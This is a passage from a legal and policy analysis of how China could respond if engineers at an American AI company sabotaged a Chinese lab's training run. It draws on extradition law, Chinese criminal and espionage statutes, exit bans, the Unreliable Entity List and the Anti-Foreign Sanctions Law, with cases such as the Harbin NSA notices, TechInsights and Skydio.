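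They would be less safe in a third country. China has extradition treaties with dozens of states, including Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. In the best-known arrest of a technology executive in transit, Canada detained Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, in 2018 at the request of the United States. She spent almost three years fighting extradition, largely over dual criminality, before a deal with American prosecutors let her go home. Extradition from Europe to China has become difficult since 2022, when the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Liu v. Poland* that a man would risk ill-treatment in prison if he were extradited to China.

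A state that does not know where a suspect will travel can ask Interpol, the international police organisation, for a *red notice*. This is a request to police worldwide to find a person and provisionally arrest them pending extradition. It is not an international arrest warrant. Each country decides what legal force to give it, and in the United States a red notice alone is not enough for an arrest. Interpol's constitution bars it from any activity of a political or military character. Interpol might issue a notice for an engineer who acted for private gain, but it would have a much stronger reason to refuse if the US government had directed the sabotage.

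### The two cybercrime conventions

Two treaties are meant to make such cases easier. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention has been in force since 2004 and has about 80 parties, including France and the United States but not China or Russia. It requires parties to criminalize acts including intentional access to a computer system without right, damage to or alteration of data, and serious interference with a system's operation. The sabotage scenario falls under all three, although parties may limit the offence of altering data to cases of serious harm.

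Each party must claim jurisdiction over offences on its territory and, with some exceptions, over those of its citizens abroad. The convention makes these offences extraditable when they carry at least a year in prison in both countries. If a party refuses extradition solely because the suspect is its own citizen, it must submit the case to its own prosecutors when the other state asks. So if the lab were in Paris, the US government could refuse to extradite the engineers, but American prosecutors would then have to consider charges, though not necessarily bring them. The convention also lets a party refuse to gather evidence on much the same grounds as the Franco-American treaty.

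The UN General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. More than 60 states, including China and Russia, signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. The United States did not sign there. The convention stays open for signature until the end of 2026 and will enter into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification. The UN's convention against organised crime also needed 40 ratifications, which took about two and a half years.

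The treaty's offences closely resemble those of the Budapest Convention, but it also expressly lets a party claim jurisdiction when the victim is one of its nationals or the state itself. A party may refuse extradition or assistance if it has substantial grounds to think the request is really meant to punish someone for their political opinions, nationality or religion. Human rights groups and technology companies have objected that the duty to share evidence is too broad, since it covers any serious crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years under the requesting state's law.

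Neither convention helps much in the original scenario. China is not a party to the Budapest Convention, and the UN convention cannot oblige the United States to cooperate unless the United States joins it. China could ask for evidence under the two countries' 2000 agreement on legal assistance, but that agreement, too, allows the United States to refuse on grounds of sovereignty or security.

### Speech and sabotage

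The French prosecutors describe their case as ordinary law enforcement. X operates in France, French law forbids Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes, and victims deserve the same protection online as elsewhere. The prosecutors said they summoned the executives to let them explain themselves and set out any "compliance measures they plan to implement" (Petrequin, 2026, *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X’s alleged “complicity” in spreading child abuse materials*).

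The Justice Department sees the same facts as censorship. In its letter, it says that France is using criminal law to control a public forum, contrary to the First Amendment of the US Constitution, and is "wrongfully regulating through prosecution the business activities of a social media platform". France's references to compliance measures lend this view some support, because negotiating a platform's future conduct is more like a regulator's work than a prosecutor's.

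The American objection is strongest for Holocaust denial and for political bias in X's algorithm. The First Amendment protects Holocaust denial, and the US government could not punish a platform for favouring one side's posts, so neither would pass a test of dual criminality. But sexual images of children are a serious crime in America too, and publishing sexual deepfakes of people without their consent has been a federal crime since 2025. X might still escape liability for such images under American law, because complicity requires more than running a service that others abuse. Even so, a blanket refusal to assist is hard to justify on free speech grounds alone.

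The free speech objection would have almost no force in a sabotage case. Breaking into a lab's machines and corrupting its data expresses no opinion, and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally damage computers without authorisation. The act can also cover computers abroad whose use affects American commerce or communications. Dual criminality would be easy to show if the company had acted alone, and American prosecutors could charge the engineers themselves. A company that only degraded its own chatbot's answers to a suspected distiller would have a better speech argument, because a foreign prosecutor would be punishing it for its product's output.

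The US government could still refuse a request for evidence, particularly one from China. If officials had directed the sabotage, the government would have a legal argument, since the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts lawfully authorised intelligence and law enforcement activity. It would also have good reason to cite national security. But if the company had acted alone, the request would probably count as notice, and even on the American view, a state must take reasonable steps once it has notice. If the government refused and the company struck again, the target state could argue that the United States had been warned and had done nothing.

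## China's wanted notices for three NSA employees

On 15 April 2025, police in Harbin, a city in northeast China, announced that they were looking for three alleged employees of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, over a series of cyberattacks. The Harbin police had far less within their reach than the French investigators, who could search an office in Paris. Engineers at an AI company who sabotaged a Chinese lab would be just as hard to arrest as these alleged government hackers, but they would face different charges and have a weaker claim to legal protection.

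### The accusation and the evidence

The police named Katheryn A. Wilson, Robert J. Snelling and Stephen W. Johnson, and said they worked for the NSA's Office of Tailored Access Operations, which breaks into foreign networks. Bodeen's *China says it’s pursuing 3 alleged U.S. operatives for carrying out cyberattacks* (2025) reports that the police did not say how they got the names or where they believed the three were. The police offered a reward but did not give the amount, according to Ali's *China accuses US of cyberattack during Asian Winter Games* (2025). The Record, in *China accuses NSA of launching cyberattacks on Asian Winter Games*, said it was unclear whether any of the three works for the US government.

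Most of the accusation concerns the Asian Winter Games, which Harbin hosted in February 2025. The NSA allegedly broke into the registration and travel systems to steal athletes' personal data, then tried to disrupt the event. According to the Reuters report by Chen, Master and Lee, *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents*, police also alleged attacks on energy, transport, water, telecommunications and defence research in the surrounding province, and on "Huawei and other enterprises". The Huawei allegation is the closest to the sabotage scenario because Huawei is a private technology company. It is also among the vaguest, because news reports of the notice mention no date or damage.

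Police also accused two American universities, the University of California and Virginia Tech, without saying what they had done. The state-run Global Times gave some of the basis in an article by Yuan (2025), *3 US agents wanted with reward for involving in cyberattacks*. It reported that investigators had traced some of the attacking internet addresses to the two universities, and that both have training or research ties to the NSA. This is weak evidence, because intruders routinely work through other people's machines and hundreds of American colleges hold NSA designations of this kind. Virginia Tech said it "does not engage in cyber attacks" and had found no evidence for the claim, according to CyberScoop's *Chinese law enforcement places NSA operatives on wanted list over alleged cyberattacks*.

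Yuan also puts the American share of the traced attacks at 63.24 percent. But Chinese investigators allege that the NSA hid its role by buying IP addresses in various countries through front organisations and renting servers in Europe and Asia. If that is true, a count of American addresses is weak evidence of what the NSA did. The three names are the most specific part of the accusation, and the police published nothing to support them. The police may be keeping better evidence secret. The United States would find it awkward to object to that, since it claims the same right to withhold evidence.

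The US embassy and the NSA did not answer reporters' questions. China's foreign ministry backed the police and said it had raised the matter with Washington. Publicity was probably part of the purpose, since the police chose China's National Security Education Day for the announcement, as MLex noted in *China issues wanted notice for US NSA agents over Harbin games cyberattacks* (2025). The notice also copied the longstanding American practice of putting Chinese military hackers on wanted posters. The United States had announced measures against 12 more Chinese nationals only a month earlier.

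In June 2025, police in Guangzhou issued a similar notice for 20 people whom they linked to Taiwan's military cyber command. They accused the 20 of a cyberattack on a local technology company and offered 10,000 yuan (about $1,390) for clues leading to their capture (Cao (2025), in *20 DPP-linked suspects face arrest warrant for cyberattack*). This time the police published photographs and identity numbers too, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Taiwan's government denied the accusation.

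In October 2025, China's security ministry accused the NSA again, this time of attacking the centre that keeps China's standard time. The ministry said it had evidence but included none in its post, the Associated Press reported in *China says the U.S. used dozens of ‘special cyberattack weapons’* (2025). Ten months later, a foreign ministry spokesman complained that the United States had never responded, according to Feng (2026) in *China rejects US cyber smear*. As of early December 2026, China was not publicly known to have issued a wanted notice accusing a private company's staff of hacking.

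### Computer crimes in Chinese law

A notice against the engineers in the scenario would have a sound legal basis. Article 6 of China's criminal code treats a crime as committed in China if either the act or its consequence takes place there (reproduced by the CECC, a US government commission, in *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China*). The engineers worked in the United States, but the training run failed in China.

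Article 8 would matter if the lab had rented its chips abroad, for example in Malaysia. It allows China to prosecute a foreigner for a crime committed abroad against the Chinese state or a Chinese citizen, if the crime carries a minimum sentence of at least three years and the act is also a crime where it took place. Serious computer sabotage would meet both conditions, but a company is not obviously a "citizen", so prosecutors might do better to argue under Article 6 that the lab's financial loss was a consequence inside China.

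Article 285 makes it a crime merely to enter a computer system in the fields of state affairs, national defence or "sophisticated science and technology", as China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015) translates it. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. A leading AI lab's cluster could well belong to the last category, and then prosecutors would not need to show any damage. A paragraph added in 2009 covers other systems. Anyone who breaks into one and takes data or seizes control faces up to three years if the circumstances are serious and three to seven if they are especially serious.

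Article 286 fits the sabotage better. It criminalizes deleting, altering or adding to the data in a computer system, or interfering with how the system functions. The sentence is up to five years if the consequences are serious, and five to fifteen years if they are especially serious.

China's highest court and prosecutors set a low threshold between the two in *Interpretation Concerning Applicable Law in Handling Criminal Cases* (2011, translated by DigiChina). A loss of 10,000 yuan qualifies as serious consequences, and a loss of 50,000 yuan, roughly $7,000, qualifies as especially serious ones. If a court counts the wasted computing as a direct loss, the lab in the scenario lost about 40,000 times the higher amount, and each engineer would face at least five years in prison. In France, five years is the maximum unless an organised group committed the offence. Since 2015, Chinese courts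 have also been able to fine the company and punish the managers responsible.

### When sabotage becomes espionage

A government order would not change whether the engineers had committed a computer crime, but it would expose them to a much more serious charge, espionage. Article 4 of China's Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, defines espionage to include network attacks, intrusions, interference and sabotage against state bodies, organisations that handle secrets, critical information infrastructure and similar targets. The definition applies only if a spy organisation or its agents carry out, instigate or fund the attack.

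In the lone version, the engineers would fall outside this provision. In the directed version, they could easily fall within it, especially if the order came from the NSA. The tolerated version is less clear, because officials who only knew of the plan did not instigate it. Chinese investigators might still suspect a secret order, and the Ministry of State Security has the power to decide who counts as a spy organisation or its agent.

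The Counter-Espionage Law provides for fines and short detention. For serious cases, prosecutors turn to Article 110 of the Criminal Law, under which anyone who accepts a mission from a spy organisation faces ten years to life, or three to ten years if the circumstances are minor. A court can impose the death penalty for especially grave harm to the state. If the charge is endangering national security, China can try a suspect who is abroad, with the approval of its top prosecutors. It can't do so for ordinary computer crime, so an engineer whose company acted alone would probably remain a suspect for as long as they stayed away.

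The government decides whether the lab's cluster is *critical information infrastructure*, which The Record describes as computer systems in sectors such as transport, energy and finance. Under regulations from 2021, each sector's regulator determines which systems qualify and informs their operators. It considers how much the sector's core business depends on the system, how much damage a failure or data leak would do, and whether the damage would extend to other sectors.

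A cluster that only trains a commercial chatbot would probably not qualify, because nothing outside the lab stops working when a run fails. It would be more likely to qualify if it also served banks or hospitals, or if it belonged to a large telecommunications operator. The saboteurs might be unable to tell whether a cluster qualifies, since regulators do not generally publish their lists.

Whether a target is classified as critical information infrastructure now matters less for other penalties. Amendments expanding the Cybersecurity Law's reach abroad took effect on 1 January 2026, as the Library of Congress reported in *China* (2026). The old text let the police ministry freeze the assets of foreigners who seriously damaged critical information infrastructure. The new text covers foreigners who endanger China's network security in general, so an attack on an ordinary commercial lab could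 be enough.

### What a notice achieves without an arrest

The three Americans named in Harbin are presumably in the United States, which will not hand them over. If they exist under those names, they cannot safely visit China. That is unlikely to change with time, because Chinese law sets no time limit on prosecuting suspects who evade an investigation after the authorities have opened a case.

Other countries pose a smaller but real risk. A Chinese police notice has no legal force abroad, so China would have to ask another government to arrest and extradite the suspect. The best recent example involves a Chinese man wanted in the United States for hacking, Xu Zewei, whom Italian police arrested while he was on holiday in Milan in July 2025. American prosecutors say that China's security ministry ordered the hacking, according to Greig's *US posts $10 million reward for accused Chinese ‘Hafnium’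 hacker* (2026), but the alleged orders did not prevent Italy from extraditing him the following April. Italy also has an extradition treaty with China, but an AI engineer wanted by China would probably be safe in Milan because European human rights law now makes such extraditions difficult. The risk would be greater in a treaty country outside Europe, such as Thailand.

A notice can also put pressure on people who are already in China. According to the State Department's *Travel advisory* (2026), Chinese authorities have stopped people from leaving the country to make a relative or associate return from abroad. They have done this even to children with US citizenship and to estranged relatives of the person they wanted. Many researchers at AI companies grew up in China and have parents there who could be stopped from leaving. The company's other employees in China would also be easy targets,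 even if they knew nothing about the sabotage.

Engineers who are still Chinese citizens are especially vulnerable. Border rules in force since 15 September 2026 let the authorities bar citizens from leaving China if they broke the law abroad in a way that endangered national security. The ban starts when they return and lasts from six months to three years. Song and Guan, lawyers who have analysed the rules, add that officials must normally give written reasons and explain how to appeal, but not in cases involving national security or a criminal investigation.

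Former Chinese citizens have some of the same problems. The State Department warns that China does not recognise dual nationality and may deny consular help to an American who enters on Chinese documents.

### Exit bans on company staff

China can use an *exit ban* to stop people from leaving the country without convicting or even accusing them of a crime. A ban can last for years, and the person may find out about it only at the airport. Most bans arise from civil litigation such as business disputes, but the authorities also use them for criminal investigations or to gain leverage over foreign companies and governments, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by Axios (2025).

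In the summer of 2025, China stopped Chenyue Mao, a managing director at the American bank Wells Fargo, from leaving the country after a trip there. Mao is a US citizen who was born in Shanghai and works in Atlanta. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that she was "involved in a criminal case" and could not go home for the time being, Wang reported in the South China Morning Post. Wells Fargo suspended its other employees' travel to China, Bloomberg reported in *Wells Fargo Halts China Travel After Banker’s Exit Blocked* (2025).

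Mao's case was a police matter, but she returned to the United States in September after talks between American and Chinese officials, according to two people quoted by the Malay Mail (2025). No public evidence links the ban to wrongdoing by the bank. China would have a far stronger reason to hold a colleague of people who had wrecked a Chinese lab's work.

Some employees fare much worse. In July 2025, a Beijing court sentenced a Japanese employee of the drug company Astellas to three and a half years in prison for espionage.

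Foreign companies have become more nervous since then. ABC News' *Foreign executives' concerns grow over China as US warns of risks* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026, three US government departments and agencies warned that recent Chinese rules increase the risk of prosecution, asset seizures and travel restrictions. It also reports that some senior executives in Europe fear getting stuck in China. China's government accuses the United States of smearing its business environment. An AI company that had attacked a Chinese lab would be sensible to keep all its staff out of China, including those who had nothing to do with the attack.

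### Immunity for officials

If one of the three alleged NSA employees were brought before a Chinese court, the United States could claim *functional immunity*, a rule of international law that protects state officials from foreign criminal courts for acts they performed in an official capacity. The reasoning is that such acts are the state's own, and one state's courts should not judge another state. The protection continues after the official leaves the job. The exceptions in a 2022 draft by the International Law Commission cover crimes such as genocide and torture, but not hacking.

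The claim might still fail. States have long tried foreign spies and saboteurs caught on their territory. In 1985, French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour. New Zealand convicted two of them of manslaughter, although France admitted they had acted on orders. The International Law Commission accepts, in the commentary on its draft, that officials have no immunity for espionage or sabotage they commit in another state without its consent to their presence and activities there. It is unsettled whether this applies to someone who acted remotely from Maryland. The United States is also poorly placed to insist on immunity for hackers, because it has charged Chinese military officers with hacking American companies.

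To claim immunity, the US government would also have to acknowledge that the defendants had acted on its behalf. In *Djibouti v. France* (2008), the International Court of Justice said that a state which claims immunity for one of its organs assumes responsibility for any wrongful act the organ committed. A claim of immunity could therefore give China the legal attribution it would otherwise have to prove. The US government avoided this problem by staying silent after the Harbin notice, which it could do because nobody was in custody.

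A company's employees ordinarily have no such immunity, because they do not act for a state. In the lone and tolerated versions of the scenario, the engineers would have no claim to it. In the directed version, they would have an arguable claim. The Commission's draft defines a state official as anyone who represents the state or exercises state functions, and engineers with written orders could say they fit that definition. But the United States would have to reveal the order to support them, and a Chinese court might still reject the claim.

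Private saboteurs are also easier to find and arrest than government hackers. Intelligence agencies hide their employees' identities and restrict their travel, while AI engineers often publish under their own names, speak at conferences abroad and work for companies with customers or suppliers in China. Engineers who took part in sabotage without their government's approval would also have committed a crime at home, and American officials would have less reason to bargain for their release than they had for a banker.

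If the engineers acted alone, the espionage charge should not apply to them. A letter from the government would expose them to that charge and a possible life sentence. It would also give them a claim to immunity, but only the US government could make that claim effective, by admitting that it had ordered the attack.

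## TechInsights and China's Unreliable Entity List

Wanted notices and exit bans target individuals, but China can also punish a whole company without going to court. The commerce ministry does this by putting the company on its Unreliable Entity List, a blacklist of foreign companies, organisations and people. On 9 October 2025 the ministry added TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to find out how they work and who made them. TechInsights had published findings that undercut China's claims to make its own advanced chips, but it had not broken into anyone's systems.

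### What TechInsights did

TechInsights is based in Ottawa and sells subscriptions to technical reports on semiconductors. In 2023 it found that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made the advanced processor in a new Huawei phone, which surprised people who thought American sanctions had put such chips out of Huawei's reach. In October 2024 it reported that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had produced Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor, although US sanctions barred Huawei from using TSMC's factories. Both companies denied this, according to ABS News Service's *Beijing Blacklists Canadian Chip Consultancy Behind Huawei Teardowns* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *China bans research company that helped unearth Huawei's use of TSMC tech* reports that TSMC faced a possible fine of $1 billion as a result of the finding.

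TechInsights then examined the next model, the Ascend 910C. On 3 October 2025 it said the samples contained parts from TSMC and the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix (Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025)). Six days later, China added TechInsights to its Unreliable Entity List.

The ministry, MOFCOM, accused all 14 entities that it listed that day of military-technical cooperation with Taiwan, "egregious statements concerning China" and helping foreign governments suppress Chinese enterprises, without specifying which entity had done what. The Taiwan accusation fits most of the 14, which are defence or counter-drone companies. The accusation of helping foreign governments fits TechInsights much better, since its findings were useful to officials enforcing American export controls.

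MOFCOM called the entities' conduct unlawful but identified no offence. Taking apart a lawfully bought product is generally legal in Canada and the United States, and Chinese courts also accept it as a defence to a claim of trade secret theft. The statutes MOFCOM cited let China act against foreigners who harm its interests. A company can therefore be listed even if it did nothing illegal in its own country and probably nothing illegal in China.

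The notice bans the 14 entities from trade with China and from new investment there. It also forbids organisations and individuals in China from doing business with them, particularly from sending them data or sensitive information. CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises exporters on security controls, notes in its Japanese-language briefing on the listing (2025) that earlier listings had mostly imposed only the bans on trade and investment. CISTEC thinks the ministry added the data ban with TechInsights in mind. The notice also names nine TechInsights affiliates, in countries including Japan, South Korea and the United States.

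No one has published a figure for what the listing cost TechInsights. The company presumably lost its Chinese subscribers. Several of the listed affiliates do market research, which is harder without data from Chinese manufacturers. But the listing did not stop the teardowns, since anyone can buy a Huawei phone outside China. In December 2025, TechInsights published *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, an analysis of the processor in Huawei's newest phone, and in March 2026 it released another report on the same chip family. Global Trade Alert, which tracks trade restrictions, shows no end date for the listing.

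### How the list works

China announced the list in May 2019, after the United States restricted exports to Huawei. The American law firm WilmerHale, in *China's MOFCOM Promulgated the Provisions on the Unreliable Entities List* (2020), describes it as a countermeasure to American export controls. A Chinese commerce ministry official said the list targeted no particular country (MOFCOM, 2020).

The rules are short. Under MOFCOM's *Provisions on the Unreliable Entity List* (2020), there are two grounds for listing a foreign entity:

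- It endangers China's sovereignty, security or development interests.
- It suspends normal transactions with a Chinese company, organisation or individual, or discriminates against them, in a way that violates normal market principles and causes serious damage.

A group of central government departments, called the *working mechanism*, decides who goes on the list. Its office is in the commerce ministry. The group can open an investigation, which it must announce, and the company may defend itself during the investigation. The group then weighs the danger to China, the damage to Chinese companies or individuals, whether the conduct complies with internationally accepted trade rules, and any other factors it considers relevant.

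The working mechanism can skip the investigation if it considers the facts clear. It did so with TechInsights, since the notice cites the article that allows a direct decision. The Provisions guarantee a hearing only during an investigation, so TechInsights had no right to a hearing.

The working mechanism can restrict a company's trade and investment, bar its staff from China, cancel their work or residence permits, impose a fine with no stated maximum, and take "other necessary measures". The ban on sending data to TechInsights presumably comes under this last power. A Chinese company that needs to trade with a listed entity can apply for permission.

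The notice may set a deadline for the company to correct its conduct, and the measures then do not apply until the deadline has passed. If the company complies in time and repairs the consequences, the working mechanism must remove it from the list. Otherwise, removal is discretionary. A company can apply for removal, but the Provisions mention no appeal to a court.

### Sabotage and closed accounts

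The company that corrupted the Chinese lab's training run would easily meet the first ground, because China regards AI as central to its development and a foreign attack on a leading lab threatens that interest. The Provisions cover conduct in "international economic, trade and other relevant activities". "Other relevant activities" is very broad, and the body that wants to list the company also interprets the phrase, so a defence lawyer would probably struggle to argue that a break-in falls outside the Provisions because it is a crime rather than trade.

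China could list the company in all three versions of the scenario because it would need only technical attribution. The list also covers individuals, so China could add the engineers and executives.

The second ground fits sabotage badly, since the company did not refuse to trade with anyone. China would not need it.

A grace period would also make little sense after the sabotage had ended, unless China used one to get compensation. The notice could give the company 60 days to repair the consequences, for instance by paying the lab its $300 million. If the company paid in time, the working mechanism would have to take it off the list.

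A lab that only cuts off Chinese users has a better defence. It can say that it never had normal transactions with people who opened accounts under false names, and that enforcing its terms of service is ordinary business practice. Its defence is weaker if it refuses customers because of who owns them, which China could call discrimination. Anthropic has done this since September 2025, when it extended its regional ban to companies whose majority owners are in China, wherever those companies operate.

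China has already used the second ground against ordinary commercial companies. In February 2025 it listed PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, and Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, for discriminating against Chinese companies. The ministry had investigated PVH for several months over a suspected boycott of Xinjiang cotton. A lab that refuses to sell to Chinese companies might be listed on the same ground.

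Arguing that American law required the cut-off would not necessarily help a company either. Tang (2020) warned in *Navigating Chinese Unreliable Entity List* that the list would create dilemmas for companies that must follow foreign sanctions in their dealings with Chinese firms. The Provisions contain no exception for a company that obeys its own government.

China would still have to find serious damage under the second ground. That would be awkward with AI models, because the commerce ministry maintains that some Chinese models are among the best in the world. But the first ground requires no dealings with a Chinese company and no proven loss, as the TechInsights case shows. If China wanted to list a lab for closing accounts, it could say that the lab was helping the US government hold back Chinese AI.

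International law would seldom prohibit such a measure, since refusing to trade with a foreign company is normally retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act. The main complication is trade law. The United States and Canada could argue that a ban on one company's goods breaches China's World Trade Organization (WTO) commitments, and China would presumably answer that WTO rules allow exceptions for essential security interests.

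### Listings as bargaining chips

China left the list empty for more than two years. In February 2023 it added the first two companies, Lockheed Martin and a missile-making unit of Raytheon, both of which had sold arms to Taiwan. Three more American defence companies followed in May 2024. The list grew quickly in 2025. China added 17 American companies in two rounds in April alone, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). It added three more in September over military technology for Taiwan, according to Xinhua's *China adds 3 U.S. firms to unreliable entity list* (2025). Two weeks later, it added TechInsights and the other 13.

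China made the April listings as part of a tariff fight with the United States and eased them as the two governments negotiated. In August 2025 it permanently ended the measures against six of the 17 companies. It suspended those against the other 11 for a year from 10 November, under the truce that Trump and Xi had reached in Busan, South Korea.

When that year ran out, China extended the suspension by only two months. Chinese companies may apply to do business with the 11, and the working mechanism approves the applications it considers eligible (Xinhua, 2026, *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms*). A suspended company is therefore better off than before but still has less freedom than one that was never listed. The United States extended some of its own suspensions at about the same time, including its suspension of export controls on affiliates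 of blacklisted companies (Ma, 2026, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*).

None of this helped TechInsights, which is Canadian and was not among the 11. An American AI company might do better, because Washington could ask for its removal in the next round of talks, but the company would have little control over the outcome. China gave relief to the April companies because relations with the United States had improved, and nothing suggests that the companies had changed their conduct. If relations worsened, an AI company could remain on the list even after correcting everything China complained about.

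### The measures of June 2026

In its most recent large round of retaliation, China used two measures other than the Unreliable Entity List. On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu, the carmaker BYD and other Chinese companies to its list of "Chinese military companies", which restricts their access to defence contracts. Two weeks later, China put ten American companies on its export control list and barred its government bodies from buying the products of 46.

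The commerce ministry said the export controls were a response to the Pentagon's "wrongful expansion" of its list and a matter of national security (Associated Press' *China hits back at US sanctions on tech giants* (2026)). This makes the measure more openly retaliatory than the TechInsights listing, which the ministry blamed on the companies' own conduct.

The export control list cuts a company off from dual-use items, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. It is narrower than the Unreliable Entity List in that the company can still buy ordinary Chinese goods and sell to Chinese customers, but it applies more widely outside China. The June notice, which Geopolitechs translates in *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations*, forbids anyone in any country to pass Chinese dual-use items to the ten companies, so a Malaysian distributor that sold them a controlled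 Chinese component would violate Chinese law.

The ten included drone makers and the two companies central to American efforts to mine and process rare earths without China, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. Squire Patton Boggs' *Dueling lists* argues that China picked companies that depend on Chinese inputs, in sectors where the restrictions would cost its own exporters almost nothing.

The *procurement ban* is weaker because it applies only to purchases by Chinese government bodies and exempts the products of American-owned companies established in China. Most of the 46 companies are arms makers that were unlikely to sell to Beijing anyway. Geopolitechs says China had never used such a ban against American companies before, and interprets it as a warning to Washington that civilian companies with sales to the Chinese state could become targets later.

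Companies have fewer legal options in China than in the United States. Alibaba and the drug services company WuXi AppTec sued in American courts within about two weeks of the Pentagon's decision. Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions* reviewed the Chinese measures and found no legal challenge to them at the time.

As of early December 2026, no frontier AI lab was publicly known to be on any of these lists. The closest cases are military technology companies that use AI, such as Anduril and Shield AI. China put both on the Unreliable Entity List in 2025 and included them in the procurement ban, but as defence suppliers.

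### China's response to pressure on its AI companies

China has had several occasions in 2026 to add an American lab to the list but has not done so. In July, after the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, American officials accused it of distilling leading American models and threatened investigations and sanctions. The commerce ministry replied that the accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to a translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. It promised "all measures necessary" against any action that substantially harmed China's interests, but at that point Washington had only made threats.

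On October 19, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing AI trade secrets. They included Ding's own start-up and MiraclePlus, an incubator that had given the start-up seed money in exchange for a stake (Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026)). The same day, the Department of Homeland Security announced that it would ban civilian government agencies from buying DeepSeek products and order them to remove any they had, according to Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026).

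The commerce ministry condemned both measures the next day. It demanded that the United States revoke the restrictions, again promised "all necessary measures", and urged the United States to make good use of the new dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)). It did not specify those measures, and no specific retaliation had become public by early December. Less than three weeks after the statement, China extended its suspensions for American companies.

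China evidently cared more about the truce than about punishing anyone over DeepSeek. That is weak evidence of how it would respond to sabotage. The attack in the scenario destroys six weeks of a lab's work, which Chinese leaders would find much harder to ignore than a procurement ban that makes DeepSeek lose some customers. China can also be hard to predict. Geopolitechs had put the chance of retaliation in June at only about 30 percent, partly because China had done nothing visible when the Pentagon listed other large companies a year earlier.

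### What a listing would cost an AI lab

OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so a ban on trade and new investment would cost them little revenue. China could fine them but would struggle to collect from companies with no money there. After an act of sabotage, their staff would be wise to avoid China anyway, so a ban on entry would have little effect. Like TechInsights, they could continue their main work.

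Labs that belong to larger companies are more exposed. Meta earned about $18 billion in 2024 from customers in China, mostly businesses that advertise to people abroad. If China banned its companies from dealing with Meta, as it did with TechInsights, Meta could lose far more than the sabotaged training run was worth. Chinese exporters would also lose a way to find customers.

A lab with no Chinese business still depends on companies that have some. The Unreliable Entity List would not directly interrupt its most important supplies, AI chips, most of which come from Taiwan, but China could put pressure on the chip designer. The Provisions do not expressly punish a foreign company for supplying a listed one, but China could argue that the supplier was endangering China's development interests. A designer that hoped to sell in China would have to take that threat seriously.

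The rest of a data centre is more vulnerable because Chinese manufacturers are major suppliers of batteries, electrical equipment and the optical parts that link AI chips. If the lab were on the Unreliable Entity List on the same terms as TechInsights, these manufacturers could not sell to it directly. The lab could partly avoid this by renting computing from an unlisted cloud company, although China might treat that as evasion and list the cloud company or its subsidiaries.

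The export control list would make it harder for a lab to buy through intermediaries, since it covers transfers by anyone anywhere. But it applies only to controlled items, so many ordinary parts would remain available. Squire Patton Boggs stresses that Chinese origin alone does not bring a product under the rules, so the lab would have to check each component. Such a listing would affect a lab that built its own data centres more than one that rented them.

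China could hurt the lab's whole industry by restricting mineral exports. Chip and fibre-optic manufacturers use gallium and germanium, and China dominates the production of both. China has banned exports of these metals and antimony to the United States but suspended the ban until 27 January 2027 (Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026)). Beijing could retaliate for sabotage just by letting the suspension expire. The lab would bear only a small part of the cost. The rest would fall on American manufacturers that had no part in the sabotage, and they would have good reason to press Washington to act against the lab.

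China could also withhold minerals from a single company. It announced sweeping controls on rare earths the day it listed TechInsights, and CISTEC thought China might refuse these materials to companies on the Unreliable Entity List. China suspended the new controls a month later as part of the truce, before it was clear whether it would do so.

China could also put pressure on the lab through its investors. The American sanctions on MiraclePlus show that a government can punish a company's backers along with the company, and China could do the same to a fund with a stake in the lab. Many large technology investors also own shares in Chinese companies, and they might demand that the lab settle with China or decline to put in more money. To freeze their assets in China, the government would need to use the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law rather than the Unreliable Entity List. That law can also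 expose companies to private lawsuits.

The lab may be most vulnerable through its customers. The ban on dealing with TechInsights covers every organisation in China, which would include the local subsidiaries of foreign companies. A German carmaker, for example, might use the lab's model throughout its business. If China listed the lab on the same terms, the carmaker's Shanghai subsidiary could no longer send the model any data. The carmaker could run a separate system in China, but if China is one of its largest markets, it may find it simpler to move the whole company to another lab's model.

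## Skydio and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law

China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 allows the government to freeze a foreign company's property and extend the punishment to its executives' families. The foreign ministry used the law on 10 October 2024 against Skydio, the largest American drone maker. Skydio had sold drones to Taiwan, which China regards as part of its territory, but had not attacked a Chinese company.

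### Skydio's batteries

The Chinese Foreign Ministry's order, *Decision on Taking Countermeasures Against U.S. Military Companies and Senior Executives* (2024), covers three companies and ten executives. Besides Skydio, the companies are the drone maker Edge Autonomy and the warship builder Huntington Ingalls. Two of the executives worked for Skydio, chief executive Adam Bry and Tom Moss, who ran its Asia-Pacific business. The ministry froze all the companies' and executives' property in China and banned everyone there from dealing with them. It also barred the executives from entering China, including Hong Kong and Macao.

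The ministry's stated reason was a recent US announcement of military aid to Taiwan. Skydio had little connection to the aid, since its only customer in Taiwan was the National Fire Agency, according to Bry's letter to customers, *China's Sanctions on Skydio*.

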